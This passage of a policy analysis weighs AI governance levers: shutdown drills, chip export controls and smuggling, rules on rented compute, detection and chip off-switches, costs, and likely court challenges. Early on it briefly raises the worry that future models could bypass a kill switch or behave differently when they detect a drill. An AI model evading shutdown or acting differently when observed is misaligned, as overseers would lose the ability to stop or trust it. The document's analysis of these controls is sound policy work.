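Emergency shutdown systems are standard at refineries and chemical plants, and Feldgoise and colleagues cite them as a precedent. Operators run drills to check that the valves close before a dangerous leak happens. A company that ran similar drills for AI could learn how long a shutdown takes, whether copies of the model keep running, which customers need a backup and whom to call at its cloud provider.

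Drills might also reduce the delay in a real emergency. Managers who can only turn off everything have a strong reason to wait for more evidence. If they could instead place a reversible limit on one group of agents, they might act within minutes. The House bill would make companies preserve weights and records, so investigators could still study the system afterwards.

A successful drill would not prove that the switch will always work. DW mentions the concern that future models could bypass a kill switch. A model that can detect a drill might also behave differently in a real emergency. Only the people who run copies of an open-weight model, their cloud providers or network operators could shut those copies down.

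The developer still controls a closed model on its own servers. In *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), Lieu cited hacks by closed-weight models in August as a reason to pass the bill that year. A tested way to stop such models seems worth requiring, even though it would work only after detection. The ambiguities that Klaassen and Frazier criticise are reasons to write a better law, and drills would help show what it should contain.

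### Would emergency shutdown slow capability growth?

Emergency shutdown orders would hardly slow capability growth unless they were long or frequent. Moran does not intend the House bill to slow it at all. *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue* quotes him as saying, "AI is going to keep advancing, and it should."

An order that only stopped a model from serving customers would leave the company with its chips and researchers. Like other limits on customers, it might even speed up research for a while. The House bill lists actions against inference, users and finished systems, but does not mention halting the training of a successor.

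A shutdown that included internal use would have more effect, because the company would lose an automated researcher. If it had to return to an older model and its effective research labour halved while its compute stayed the same, its software progress would slow by about 32% under Greenblatt's formula. A month-long order would therefore set the company back about ten days. Its competitors would not slow down unless they received orders too.

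The threat of a shutdown could slow companies indirectly. To avoid an incident, they might test models for longer or give agents less freedom. Nobody has measured this effect, and a company that trusted its safeguards might take more risks instead.

California's advisers separately recommended measures that could slow growth much more. They want the state to have the power to cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement, and to make companies disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development. The cap would apply during internal use, before an incident. But recursive self-improvement also lacks an agreed evaluation method, so the state would need to limit something measurable instead, such as the compute used for automated research.

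## How well could each lever be enforced?

Most of the levers are still proposals, so the best evidence on enforcement comes from US export controls on AI chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and people with a lot of money at stake have spent four years looking for ways around the restrictions. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls, already does much of what a licensing authority would need to do.

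### What the export controls restrict

Exporters need a US licence to send China any AI chip above certain performance limits, including chips that foreign factories make with American technology. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of those operations. An H100's 16-bit rating gives a TPP of roughly 15,800 (990 × 16), and its 8-bit rating gives the same result.

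Some ways around the controls were legal. The 2022 rules covered powerful chips only if they also had fast connections to other chips, so Nvidia made the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections, for Chinese customers. The US government banned it a year later. By then the Chinese company DeepSeek was able to get enough H800s to train its V3 model, which used 2,048 of them according to its technical report.

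Foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies were another problem. On 31 May 2026 the Bureau confirmed that they need a licence wherever they are located. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that Chinese firms might have bought Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips without licences for 18 months, though Trump administration officials disagreed about whether the loophole had ever existed.

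The government also still lets Nvidia sell the H200, a chip one generation older than Blackwell, to China case by case, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). China's stock of American chips therefore includes some smuggled chips and many bought legally.

### How many chips do smugglers get through?

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because the figures were inferred from press reports and other scattered evidence.

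In July 2025 the Financial Times used a more direct method, drawing on sales contracts, company filings and interviews, and concluded that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. At about $31,000 each, the price of an H100 in 2025, that would be 32,000 chips, or nearly 130,000 a year. This is close to the median for 2024, but the agreement may be partly coincidence, since many of the chips were newer and more expensive than the H100.

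A single cluster of 140,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about three weeks, while a cluster of 10,000 would take about ten months. But smugglers usually sell in smaller lots to many buyers, so the estimates do not show that any Chinese developer has a smuggled cluster of that size.

Prosecutors have caught some large operations. In December 2025 the US Justice Department described a network that had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company and had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. At $31,000 a chip, that is about 5,000 chips, less than 4% of the estimated trade in 2024. There have been other cases, but it would take many to account for most of the trade.

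Fines alone may not deter smugglers who expect to get away with it. US law allows a civil fine of twice the value of a transaction. If a smuggler's profit is half the value of each shipment and officials catch one shipment in ten, the expected fine is 20% of the value, well below the profit. The expected fine would exceed the profit only if officials caught more than a quarter of shipments. Violators also risk up to 20 years in prison, but American courts can't easily jail an organiser who stays in China.

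The biggest current investigation concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips. US prosecutors are investigating whether it helped smuggle them to China, which the company denies (The Business Times, *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). US officials also suspect Megaspeed of selling Chinese companies remote access to chips (McQue, *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, 2026). The New York Times found that a related company, Speedmatrix, had run Nvidia chips in the Malaysian state of Johor for the Chinese company Alibaba (Tan, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, 2026). An inspector counting the chips in Johor might not have detected this use, because every chip could have been in its proper place.

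### Did the controls slow Chinese developers?

Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a gap that ranged from four to fourteen months.

One explanation is that the controls work and Chinese companies would have caught up if they had had more chips. The size of the gap fits this quite well. Parrack puts the American compute advantage at about ninefold, and effective training compute at the frontier, which includes gains from better algorithms, grows roughly 27-fold a year. At that rate, a developer with one-ninth of the compute and equally good algorithms would be about eight months behind.

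This calculation assumes that the national totals reflect the sizes of the largest training runs. It also does not show that export controls caused the difference in compute. American companies had more money to spend on data centres and might have been well ahead without any controls.

The controls may also leak, and smuggled and rented chips may have kept the gap from growing. Distillation could have had the same effect. Chinese researchers may also have found better algorithms because they were short of chips, in which case the controls encouraged some of the progress they were meant to prevent. More than one of these explanations could be true, and nobody can observe what China would have built without the controls. The controls have most likely delayed Chinese developers by some months, but they have clearly not stopped them from following the frontier.

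### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

Chinese companies could rent chips abroad because the Bureau decided in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that the export rules did not cover providing computing power through the cloud, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), treats large-scale renting of computing power much like an export, although it does so by regulating the chips. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if it knows that the centre will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. If a data centre takes on such customers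 after receiving its chips, its owner or operator needs the licence.

Reports give different dates for the rule because it appeared in stages. The Bureau's press release is dated 15 November 2026, the Bureau filed the text for public inspection on 16 November, and the rule took effect on 19 November. Data centres that already served these customers above the threshold have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The public can comment until 19 January 2027.

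The threshold is 12 million TPP, so in H100s it is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

A cluster of this size would take just over a year to complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. The threshold is far lower than the 101,000 H100s above which the American order of 2023 required companies to report a cluster. The threshold covers both single data centres and "linked" ones, which Morrison Foerster describes as sites that share resources and balance work between them.

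Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau sees an unusually high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files the required reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

The new rule requires data centres and exporters to investigate their customers, including who indirectly owns them, which is more than an earlier proposal required of providers. The Cloud Security Act, which two members of Congress introduced in June 2026, would let cloud companies report suspected misuse voluntarily, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

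A customer could still avoid the rule by renting 700 H100s at each of several unconnected sites, as long as its work did not need them to act as one cluster. It could also claim to be running an online shop's recommendation system, which the rule exempts. Recommendation systems run on many of the same chips as other AI models, so somebody would have to check the claim. The licensing duty also depends on what a supplier knows. American export law counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge, which discourages deliberate ignorance, but prosecutors would still have to prove that awareness.

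The early reaction suggests that data centre owners expect the rule to matter. On 17 November, shares in MN Holdings, a Malaysian company tied to data centres, fell by as much as 19.35%, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026). A week later the United States put Megaspeed and six related entities on its trade blacklist. Malaysia's trade ministry promptly had data centre operators told not to host them, lease them space or provide them services, according to Mustaffa's *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (2026). Mustaffa also quotes a former project manager who thought that up to half of the contracted future data centre capacity in South-east Asia "may not happen".

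But other policies are affecting the same investors. In November President Trump announced a plan to restrict American companies from building data centres abroad, which analysts think could delay projects in Malaysia, according to Xinhua's *Data center projects in Malaysia likely affected by U.S. reshoring* (2026). The deadline for existing services also hasn't arrived, so it is too early to tell how much Chinese training the rule will prevent.

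### What can inspectors detect?

**Power use** is good for finding large data centres. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and the rest of the server and the cooling roughly double that. A cluster of 101,000 H100s would need about 140 megawatts, as much as a small city, which its owner could hardly hide from the electricity company.

Smaller clusters are much easier to hide among ordinary data centres. The 8,000 H100s that could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run in a year would need only about 11 megawatts. Malaysia has 117 data centres with a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts, according to Mustaffa, or an average of around 200 megawatts each. An illegal cluster of that size would add about 6% to the demand of an average site. An electricity meter also can't distinguish training a new model from serving customers with an old one.

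**Satellite images** show construction, power lines and cooling equipment. Epoch AI already uses them, along with building permits, to estimate the capacity of large data centres. Thermal images help because nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, which has to leave the building. Those from public satellites are coarse, though, with each pixel covering an area about 100 metres across. An operator could also put a cluster underground or next to a factory that already gives off heat. These methods have no established error rate against someone who is trying to hide a cluster, so relying on them alone would be unwise.

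**Billing records** are more precise because they count a customer's chip-hours, but they miss chips that companies own and jobs that a customer splits across providers or false names.

**Workload classification** tries to tell what a chip is doing from its activity, such as its power draw and network traffic. Even the 95% accuracy that Ansari cites for undisguised work would produce a lot of false alarms. Suppose that an authority screens 10,000 large jobs, 100 of which are illegal training runs, and that the classifier is right 95% of the time for both kinds of job:

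| | Illegal runs | Legal jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Actual number | 100 | 9,900 |
| Flagged by the classifier | 95 | 495 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 9,405 |

Only 95 of the 590 alarms, about one in six, would be correct, so an alarm would be poor evidence for a fine or a shutdown. The classifier would still be very useful for deciding where to look, because an auditor could investigate 590 jobs. A company that knew how the classifier worked could change its jobs to avoid detection, perhaps by adding pauses or mixing training with other work.

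Chip registries make inspections much more effective, because an inspector can pick serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips. If a company has secretly moved 5% of its chips, a random check of 100 has a 99.4% chance of finding at least one missing. If it has moved only 0.1%, the chance is about 10%, so inspectors need to check many more chips to find small diversions reliably.

The inspections also have to be unannounced. Otherwise a company can bring the missing chips back for the day or move illegal ones out. Chips that a factory made secretly, or that smugglers removed from the records years ago, would never come up in the sample.

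**Whistleblowers** can reveal things that instruments miss, such as a deliberate decision to label capabilities research as safety work. Their value depends on how many people know. If each person had an independent 2% chance of reporting a violation in a given year, the chance that at least one would report it that year would be 64% if 50 people knew and about 10% if five did. As AI agents do more of the research, breaking the rules may require fewer people, so whistleblowing could become less reliable just as the research gets more dangerous.

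The methods work better together. For example, an unexplained rise in power use might justify a surprise inspection, and the inspector could then compare the chips in the building with the registry and billing records. Combining the methods should make it very hard to hide a frontier-sized cluster in a country that cooperates, though small experiments would remain easy to hide.

### Checking where a chip is

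Inspectors can't visit every data centre often, so several proposals would have chips confirm their own location. The usual method measures the delay of a signal:

1. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

A signal in an optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Because it has to go both ways, a reply that arrives within one millisecond must come from less than 100 kilometres away. If a company says its chip is in Johor and a server in Singapore gets a reply in three milliseconds, the chip must be within 300 kilometres of the server. If smugglers had taken the chip to Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres away, the reply would take at least 26 milliseconds.

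A fast reply is strong evidence that the chip is near the server, because no signal can travel faster than light. A slow reply is much weaker evidence that the chip is far away, because a busy network can also cause delays. The server would have to repeat the test many times, and inspectors might have to visit if the replies stayed slow. Someone who managed to tamper with the chip without destroying it could cheat by extracting its secret key and putting it in a device near the server.

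Running the checks should be cheap. For example, if 100 servers covered a million chips and each server cost $10,000 a year, the total would be $1 million a year, or $1 per chip. Each chip costs about $31,000 to buy. Designing and securing the system would cost more, especially if existing chips needed new hardware.

The industry has sent mixed messages about whether chip tracking is practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could do it. Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not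 respond to requests for comment. The physics is simple enough to make Foster's account believable, but a working test would not show that the system could hold up against smugglers.

The Chip Security Act was close to passing in early December 2026. On 8 December a senior House Republican released the final text of the annual defence bill, which includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). The bill would also ban exports of Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and require the Commerce Department to license remote access, which would make it harder for a later administration to drop the November rule. On 9 December The Business Times expected Congress to pass the new controls within days.

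The Act may not lead to signal-based checks at all. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March, under which periodic inspections of the buyer's site could be enough. Rehman objects that the text does not require these inspections to be random. The Commerce Department would have a year to require some form of security mechanism on exported chips, until the end of the second year to assess stronger ones, and two more years to require them. If the final text kept these deadlines and became law in December 2026, the stronger mechanisms might not be compulsory until December 2030.

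Location checks would also leave some of the hardest problems unsolved. They can't show who is using a chip remotely, so the chips that Speedmatrix reportedly ran for Alibaba would have passed. The committee's version applies only to exported chips, so it would not help an authority enforce a cluster licence inside the United States.

### Three kinds of violator

**A domestic company** is the easiest violator to police because it has a known address, employees who can talk to investigators, and assets that a court can seize. Cluster licensing suits it because the authority can inspect its buildings and compare several kinds of records.

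The government can also threaten to stop the company from buying new chips, which is more serious than a fine and would hurt even a very rich company. If the company and its competitors started the year with equal compute, and theirs grew fourfold while its own stayed the same, it would end the year with a quarter of theirs.

The hard part is enforcing limits on research inside a legal cluster, because they depend on the company labelling its work honestly. The company might also train abroad. The November rule exempts American companies from the licence requirement for the five countries, so a domestic licensing law would have to cover their foreign clusters too.

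An off-switch would give the authority more certainty, because the authority could stop a company's chips without the company's cooperation. But if officials approve every renewal based on what the company tells them, they will have as much trouble detecting forbidden research as they would with a licence.

A criminal or private group usually can't build a frontier cluster. 8,000 H100 chips alone would cost about $250 million, and the group would also need a building, a power supply and skilled staff. Licensing therefore excludes such a group mainly by making large purchases easier to notice.

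Such a group is more likely to misuse someone else's model or rent chips under a false name. Customer checks are the most relevant defence, and they work reasonably well against people who lack good false documents. They don't stop the group from running an open-weight model, which it could do on a few chips without being noticed by the electricity company or in satellite images.

An off-switch could disable stolen chips if the thieves could not renew the authorisation. But the chips would need to have the switch before they were stolen, and millions of existing chips do not have one.

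A state is the hardest violator to stop, because it can hide data centres on military land, keep inspectors out and protect the people involved. It can also build its own chips without any reporting function. A foreign government has no reason to comply with an American licence or a shutdown order.

The United States can still restrict what such a state can buy. The defence bill would push American allies to limit sales of chipmaking equipment to China, and the November rule makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use factories in other countries. These measures depend on the concentrated supply chain, so they will weaken if China learns to make enough advanced chips itself.

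Smaller states are easier to influence. The Bureau has threatened import restrictions and tighter chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion. Such threats can work on Malaysia, for example, because the United States was its largest foreign investor in the first nine months of 2026 and it wants American chips for its data centres. Its quick response to the Megaspeed blacklist suggests that the threat is credible. But a government can cooperate in public and still do little to look for violations, so the results of surprise inspections would be better evidence of enforcement than its announcements.

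The table compares the levers for a country that has the laws and staff to use them.

| Lever | How officials would detect violations | Likely penalty | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster licensing | Power use, satellite images, chip registry, surprise inspections | Fines, loss of the licence, no new chips | Small or foreign clusters, and forbidden work inside legal ones |
| Controls on chip buyers and renters | Customer checks, billing records, location checks | Fines, prison, a place on the trade blacklist | False names, smuggling and divided jobs |
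| Controls on model users | Identity checks, monitoring of requests | Loss of the account, prosecution | Open-weight or stolen models, and resold access |
| Limits on research | Job logs, audits, interviews, whistleblowers | Fines, loss of the licence | Small experiments, and research under a false label |
| Chip off-switch | Missed renewals, signs of tampering | The chip slows or stops | Older chips, foreign chips and successful tampering |
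| Emergency shutdown | Incident reports, company logs, outside evaluators | Daily fines, a court order | Late detection, and copies on computers outside the company's control |

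## What would each lever cost, and who would pay?

Staff, inspections and audits would probably cost a leading AI company little compared with what it spends on chips. Delayed models, lost sales and misuse of the controls could cost far more, and people outside the company would bear much of that cost.

### Compliance, inspections and new chips

Suppose a leading developer hired 200 people to keep records, deal with inspectors and apply for licences, at $300,000 each a year. The $60 million annual cost would be about 0.15% of Anthropic's computing bill, which was running at almost $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026. A company with 800 H100s, worth about $25 million, might need five such people, at a cost of $1.5 million a year, or 6% of the price of its chips.

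In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Scott Alexander guesses that the AI Futures Project's Plan A would raise the price of AI chips by "a few percent", but says he doesn't know. An increase of 3% would add $930 to the price of a $31,000 chip, or about $94 million to a cluster of 101,000. Alexander notes that the price of a given amount of computing power falls by 30% a year, which would cancel out a 3% increase in about a month. His guess doesn't include what owners would lose if the rules limited how they used their chips.

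The January 2026 rule on selling chips to China has already created some costs of this kind. Chips made abroad must enter the United States for laboratory tests and would presumably be subject to a 25% tariff, according to *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). On a chip imported at $31,000, the tariff would be $7,750, on top of the cost of the test. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the Chinese importer must also keep banned organisations from using the chips remotely.

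A chip off-switch needs new hardware. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a design whose extra circuits would take up only about 0.5% of an H100-sized chip, so the main burden would be engineering work and time. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls, and that another four years would pass before enough chips had them.

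Some designs would also pass all of a chip's data through a separate guard processor, which might slow the chip down. Ansari found no published estimate of the slowdown. If it were 1%, the owners of a million chips would lose the work of 10,000, worth about $310 million. The cheapest option is to adapt the performance counters that H100s already have, but Ansari considers these the easiest to tamper with.

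### Lost business and delayed models

The November 2026 rule on rented chips disrupted business within days. Dell and Supermicro told buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia that Nvidia would not let their server orders ship, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026), citing the Financial Times. Aolani, a Singapore cloud company, had planned to rent computing power to ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent. Some of Aolani's bankers have stopped issuing credit worth about $500 million, and ByteDance may drop out. An executive at another provider complained that nobody knew how to apply for a licence, even though the 90-day deadline was approaching.

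Some of these sales may only be delayed. Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026) reported on 1 December that Nvidia had told local partners the suspension was temporary. As long as chips are scarce, Nvidia can also sell them to other buyers, but the owner of a half-built data centre in Malaysia can't move it to another country.

Malaysia has a lot to lose. Data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, or RM123.5 billion across 86 projects, according to Mustaffa. A former project manager told him that operators may have reserved large amounts of electricity expecting Chinese customers to use half of it. The operators would owe penalties if the power weren't used. Morrison Foerster advises that operators with several linked sites may also have to separate the computing they sell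 to Chinese companies from the rest.

A domestic licensing system could be expensive if it left finished clusters idle. At $2 an hour each, 101,000 H100s would rent for about $4.8 million a day, so a 90-day wait for approval would cost around $436 million. The licensing authority could avoid most of that cost by reviewing the application during construction. It could also let the company serve customers while the company waited for permission to train.

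Moving chips from research to customers would reduce the loss in a similar way. In Larsen and Dean's example, customers end up with about 2.7 times as much compute. The company would have to find buyers for the extra compute, probably by cutting prices. It would also give up some future income from better models.

The delay would eventually affect customers too. Gan compares two ways to find more compute for safety research. Taking it from customers reduces their current service but doesn't delay new models. Taking it from capabilities research delays new models and their benefits to customers. Gan finds that customers lose less overall under the first option if the future models would be much more useful. More access to today's AI is therefore poor compensation for customers with problems it can't solve.

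People with incurable diseases are the clearest example of those a slowdown could harm. Cancer kills nearly 10 million people a year worldwide. If AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, and a one-year freeze on compute delayed this by five and a half months, about 460,000 more people would die of cancer.

The actual loss could be much lower, because clinical trials take years however fast AI improves, and scientists could keep using existing models during the freeze. Some proposals would also exempt specialised scientific systems. But the loss could be higher if AI sped up research on many diseases at once. Delays in energy or materials science would add losses that are even harder to count.

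Whether the freeze is worth 460,000 lives depends on how dangerous fast development is. That number is about 0.006% of the world's population, so the freeze would be expected to save more lives than it lost if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than 0.006 percentage points. People who think the danger is real will consider that a low threshold, while those who agree with Huang that fears of extinction are unscientific will see only the lives lost. Slowing down could also increase the danger if a less careful country took the lead, though Parrack thinks pacing may slow the United States little or not at all overall.

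### Would a remote off-switch create a new target?

Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., made the company's case against kill switches in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. He calls them "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and compares them to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake of a car it has sold. He notes that Nvidia's chips are used in MRI machines, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars. Good security uses several layers of protection so that no single flaw can stop a whole system, but a kill switch is a single point of failure by design.

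He also cites the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. It encrypted people's communications but gave the government a way to read them. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and users distrusted it because the government had that access.

This precedent is only partly relevant. The Clipper Chip exposed private messages, while an off-switch can stop a chip without revealing any data. Reber's strongest language is about secret backdoors, but buyers would know about a legally required switch. Most proposals cover the AI chips in data centres, not those in game consoles or MRI machines. His concern about a single point of failure still applies, because hospitals and other essential services may depend on models that run in those data centres.

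Petrie's design would put thousands of small "security blocks" in each chip. Each block would stop part of the chip's work unless it had recently received a licence signed with the authority's secret key. Anyone using a stolen chip would first have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the chip. The blocks don't stop someone from shutting down other people's chips by attacking the authority that signs the licences, so Petrie proposes separate protections for the keys.

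If an attacker destroyed every copy of the keys, the chips would stop working permanently. Petrie therefore proposes keeping encrypted backups in several places. If an attacker stole the keys instead, they could issue unlimited licences. The part of the chip that checks signatures is fixed at the factory, so the authority could not simply switch existing chips to a new key. Using different keys for different batches of chips would limit the damage, as would requiring several organisations to sign each licence.

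Protection against theft can make sabotage easier, though. Suppose five organisations each hold a key:

| Signatures a licence needs | Keys a thief must steal to unlock the chips | Organisations that must lose their keys or refuse to sign to stop the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |

Requiring three signatures is a reasonable compromise. Backups would make the keys harder to destroy, but they would not help if three of the organisations refused to sign.

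Network failures are another danger. To guard against them, Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or even hand-carried storage devices as a backup. But in his design a chip's remaining allowance resets to zero whenever it powers on, so after a power cut it would need a new licence even if the old one had days left, and the network might be down at the same time. If a million chips stopped for a day, the lost rental value would be about $48 million, and customers who depended on them could lose much more.

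Even the suspicion of a kill switch can make foreign buyers uneasy. After the United States lifted its restrictions on Nvidia's H20 chip, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain whether the chip had a backdoor, according to PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor says Nvidia*. Nvidia said it did not. If American chips did have kill switches, more foreign customers might buy chips from other countries. Nvidia booked $104 billion of revenue through its Singapore subsidiary in 2025, according to TechSpot, so losing 5% of that revenue would cost it about $5 billion a year. Lost sales would also leave the United States with control over fewer of the world's chips.

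### Surveillance and political power

People who want strict controls on AI chips often compare the chips to uranium. Opponents reply that uranium has only two main uses, bombs and electricity, so inspectors can guard it without monitoring anyone who uses electricity. AI chips have a huge number of legitimate uses, and opponents argue that no known technical method can pick out only the dangerous uses while keeping the rest private, so strict controls would intrude on everyone. They also worry that whoever ran the controls could use them to stay in power, especially while many democracies are weakening. Some opponents still accept export controls and customer checks.

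Alexander thinks chip rules would be more like ordinary industrial regulation. He compares Plan A with the American rules for potentially addictive medicines such as Xanax. Under those rules, factories register with the government and accept inspections, and pharmacies record each sale in a database, yet a 30-day supply of Xanax costs only $14. He estimates that Plan A would make the AI chip industry more annoying to work in than about 95% of American industries, up from about 50% now. The rules should also be easier to enforce than those for medicines because fewer, larger companies make chips.

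Alexander's comparison with the rules for medicines is less reassuring than he intends. He admits that those rules cause missed prescriptions and occasional severe shortages. The pharmacy database also records what individual patients take, the kind of monitoring that critics of chip controls fear.

Alexander is persuasive about rules that track where chips are, since a register of large data centres reveals little about ordinary people. But Plan A would also make data centres prove what code they are running, and the critics have a point about that requirement. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a partial solution, a tamper-proof processor that could confirm, for example, that a training run stayed below a limit without revealing the model or its data. Early versions might have to compromise on security and use only simple rules. Even a perfect version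 of this check would show only how large a run was, and a small run can still be dangerous. The critics' objection therefore still stands, although it is weaker against a limit on size than against a ban on particular uses.

False alarms add to the loss of privacy, and they cost money to investigate. At $20,000 per investigation, the 495 legal jobs flagged in the earlier screening example would cost about $10 million. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns that overly detailed hardware rules could produce false positives and compliance costs that push users towards unregulated alternatives. The honest users who stayed would then pay for the system.

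Alexander also points out that people already put up with a lot of surveillance. Banks check their customers' transactions, and AI companies read some conversations. About a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to warn the police about a user who later killed eight people in Canada, and the company decided not to. But existing surveillance is a weak argument for adding more. Plan A would require consumer AI services to keep no data, which would protect users better than they are now but leave auditors with fewer records to check.

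Both sides worry about concentrated power. Alexander expects that without regulation, one company would win the race and its government would become involved. Plan A predicts that under its rules, about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter of the leader's compute by 2035. Alexander is less optimistic, because a government could adopt the ban on new open-weight models but drop the requirement to publish research. This risk is serious because the parts of the plan that concentrate power are also the ones a government would find most useful. In 2026, unpublished rules decided who could use the newest American models, which is a reason to put the safeguards and restrictions in the same law.

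### Would American courts block the rules?

In *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024) expect objections over privacy and trade secrets. Their main example is the FBI's 2016 attempt to make Apple help it unlock a suspected terrorist's iPhone. Apple fought the demand, but the FBI paid someone else to break into the phone before the court could rule, so it is still unsettled whether the government can force a company to give this kind of help. The government would have a stronger case under a law that required off-switches, because Congress would have specifically required them, whereas the FBI was relying on a general statute from 1789.

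Companies could challenge inspections under the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made hotels show police their guest records on demand, with no chance to object first to a neutral decision-maker. The Court allows more intrusive inspections in a few closely regulated industries, such as mining and gun sales, but data centres might not qualify. Inspectors could still ask a judge for a warrant without telling the company, so a challenge would probably change how inspections work without preventing them.

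Restrictions on research look the most vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. A ban on publishing AI algorithms would face a similar challenge, and the government would need strong evidence of danger to defend it. A limit on cluster size has much less to do with speech. Companies might argue that training a model is expression, but courts would probably be more lenient towards a rule that applied regardless of the model's purpose.

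Owners could also argue that a limit on their chips takes their property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids. Courts usually consider how much money the owner loses, what the owner could reasonably have expected and what the rule is for. A company that can still serve customers keeps much of the value of its chips, so its claim would be fairly weak. The claim would be stronger if the government permanently disabled chips the company had bought before the law existed. The Supreme Court also treats some trade secrets as property, so a rule requiring companies to publish detailed records could face a similar claim.

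In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors close dangerous surface mines immediately and hold a hearing afterwards. A similar power to order emergency AI shutdowns could survive a legal challenge if companies got a prompt review. The AI Kill Switch Act provides for one, but it sets no standard of proof, and companies could contest that omission.

A president who created a licensing system without Congress would be in a much weaker legal position, because the Supreme Court expects Congress to clearly authorise decisions of great economic importance. Export controls have a firmer basis in existing law. Even so, Morrison Foerster calls some of the November rule's statements about the legality of earlier data centre deals "contestable", so companies may fight any attempt to punish them for past business.

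Chip makers, small developers and researchers who publish their methods may be more likely to sue than the largest AI companies. They would have more to lose and less reason to stay on good terms with a licensing authority. Bernabei and colleagues note that the largest companies had already shown some willingness to work with the government.

### Who ends up paying

The company that pays first can often pass the cost on. A chip maker that redesigns its chips can charge cloud companies more, which can then raise their own prices. A government could protect small users by funding inspections through a fee on each chip in a large cluster. If the fee were $10 a year per H100-equivalent, a developer with a million H100-equivalents would pay $10 million a year, and a university whose cluster was below the size threshold would pay nothing.

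In the table, "unpriced" marks a cost that has no figure attached.

| | Cluster licensing | Access controls | Chip off-switch | Emergency shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct cost | Staff, audits and inspections, perhaps $60 million a year for a large developer | Customer checks (unpriced), and a 25% tariff on some exported chips | Redesign (unpriced) and years of development | Shutdown controls and drills (unpriced) |
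| Economic cost | Later models, and $4.8 million a day if a cluster of 101,000 H100s sits idle | Lost cloud business, including $500 million of credit for one company | Lost foreign sales, about $5 billion a year if Nvidia lost 5% of its Singapore revenue | Interrupted services (unpriced) |
| Security cost | Leaks of company secrets | Leaks of customer records | Stolen or destroyed keys | Hackers could trigger a shutdown |
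| Civil and political cost | Favouritism, and fewer new competitors | Surveillance, and officials who choose the customers | Government power over privately owned chips | Mistaken or politically motivated orders |
| Strongest legal challenge | Searches without a warrant, or a system without Congress's approval | Free speech, if the rules restrict research | Loss of property, if chips stop permanently | Lack of a fair hearing |
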